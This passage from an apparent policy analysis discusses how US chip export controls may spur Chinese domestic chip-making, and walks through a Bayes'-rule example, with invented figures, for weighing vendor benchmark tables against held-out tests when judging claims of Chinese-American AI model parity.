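The controls might also weaken their own effect over time. Chan argues that they slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chip-making in the medium and long term, because they give the government and AI companies a reason to build a supply chain that the US can't cut off. After the November rule, experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) made the same argument. Lau likewise told investors that the American embargo would slow AI but that the domestic supply chain would catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

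Chinese chip suppliers have grown. They held 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites from the market research firm IDC, and Huawei accounted for about half of that. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent before 2023. For 2026, Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators.

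Neither set of figures shows that China is replacing the compute it has lost. A domestic supplier's market share rises when export controls block its main rival's sales, even if the supplier makes no more chips than before. Huawei's 750,000 figure is a target, and SemiAnalysis thought Chinese factories could supply enough memory for far fewer Ascend 910Cs than that, though the same memory would be enough for more chips if each chip needed less.

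China's chip factories are a further limit. The Netherlands' ASML makes the only machines that print the finest circuits in volume, and it can't sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines and expose each layer several times, which raises the cost and ruins more chips. Chan cites a report that they aim to increase advanced chip output from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a year to 100,000 within one to two years. The target doesn't show how many of those chips will work.

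It is also hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused. In 2014, eight years before the first broad AI chip rule, China set out to become a leader in every major part of the industry by 2030. Chan's view that the controls made a long-standing ambition urgent is plausible, but it depends on what would have happened without them, as does the claim that they slowed Chinese models.

Over the next year or two, Chinese chips matter to parity claims mainly because each Huawei chip that serves customers can free an Nvidia chip for training. TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) reports that Lau expects the domestic supply chain to gradually take on the work of serving customers, while training suffers in the short term. Chinese chips could have a much larger effect by 2030. Rhodium forecasts an American compute advantage of 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 times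 if it grows quickly. Those advantages correspond to lags of 31 months and 18 months, assuming efficiency improves threefold a year and the follower's compute doesn't grow.

### Combining the controls with test results

Suppose a Chinese company announces that its new model equals the best American one on long coding jobs. A reader knows about the chip controls, has seen the results table the company published at launch, and is waiting for results on held-out tests, whose tasks no developer has seen. The reader can combine these three pieces of evidence using Bayes' rule. The figures in this example are invented.

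A reader who knows about the chip shortage and earlier Chinese models might expect 200 out of 1,000 claims like this one to be true, a starting probability of 20 per cent. Nearly all vendors with a true claim, say 90 per cent, have a good launch table. Vendors with a false claim can often produce one too, say 50 per cent of the time, by choosing their tests. Good tables would then accompany 180 true claims and 400 false ones, so seeing a good table raises the probability that a claim is true from 20 per cent to 31 per cent (180 out of 580).

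Held-out tests separate true claims from false ones much better. Suppose 80 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones pass. Of the 580 claims with good tables, 144 true ones and 40 false ones would then pass, so a claim that passes has a 78 per cent chance of being true. Of the 396 that fail, 36 are true, or 9 per cent.

| Starting probability | After a good vendor table | If held-out tests agree | If held-out tests disagree |
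|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 62% | 4% |
| 20% | 31% | 78% | 9% |
| 40% | 55% | 91% | 21% |

The other rows show that test results change the estimate more than views about the controls do. Somebody who thinks the controls work very well might start with a 10 per cent chance that a claim is true, and somebody who thinks they hardly matter might start with 40 per cent. The two still disagree after the tests, but both think a claim that passed is probably true and one that failed is probably false.

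Facts about chips should count only once, in the starting probability. When a model has passed good held-out tests, it is a mistake to mark it down again because its developer "can't have had the chips", since the tests measured the finished model, whatever hardware trained it. If the result is surprising, the reader should check the tests for leaked tasks or an unfair set-up, and then consider whether the estimate of the developer's chips was wrong.

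The starting probability should also depend on the exact claim. It should be much higher for parity with a six-month-old model than for parity with the newest one, since several measured lags are shorter than six months. News about chips should change the probability for models that haven't been trained yet. The November rule is a reason to be more doubtful about a flagship model trained in the spring of 2027, but not about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was already on sale.

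A weak test should change the reader's estimate less than the table suggests. On AISI's simulated office network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded three times and Claude Mythos 5 twice. A result that close is perhaps only twice as likely if the models are equal as if they aren't. Starting from the same 31 per cent, it would raise the probability of parity to about 47 per cent. A second test with different tasks would add more evidence than ten more attempts on the same network.
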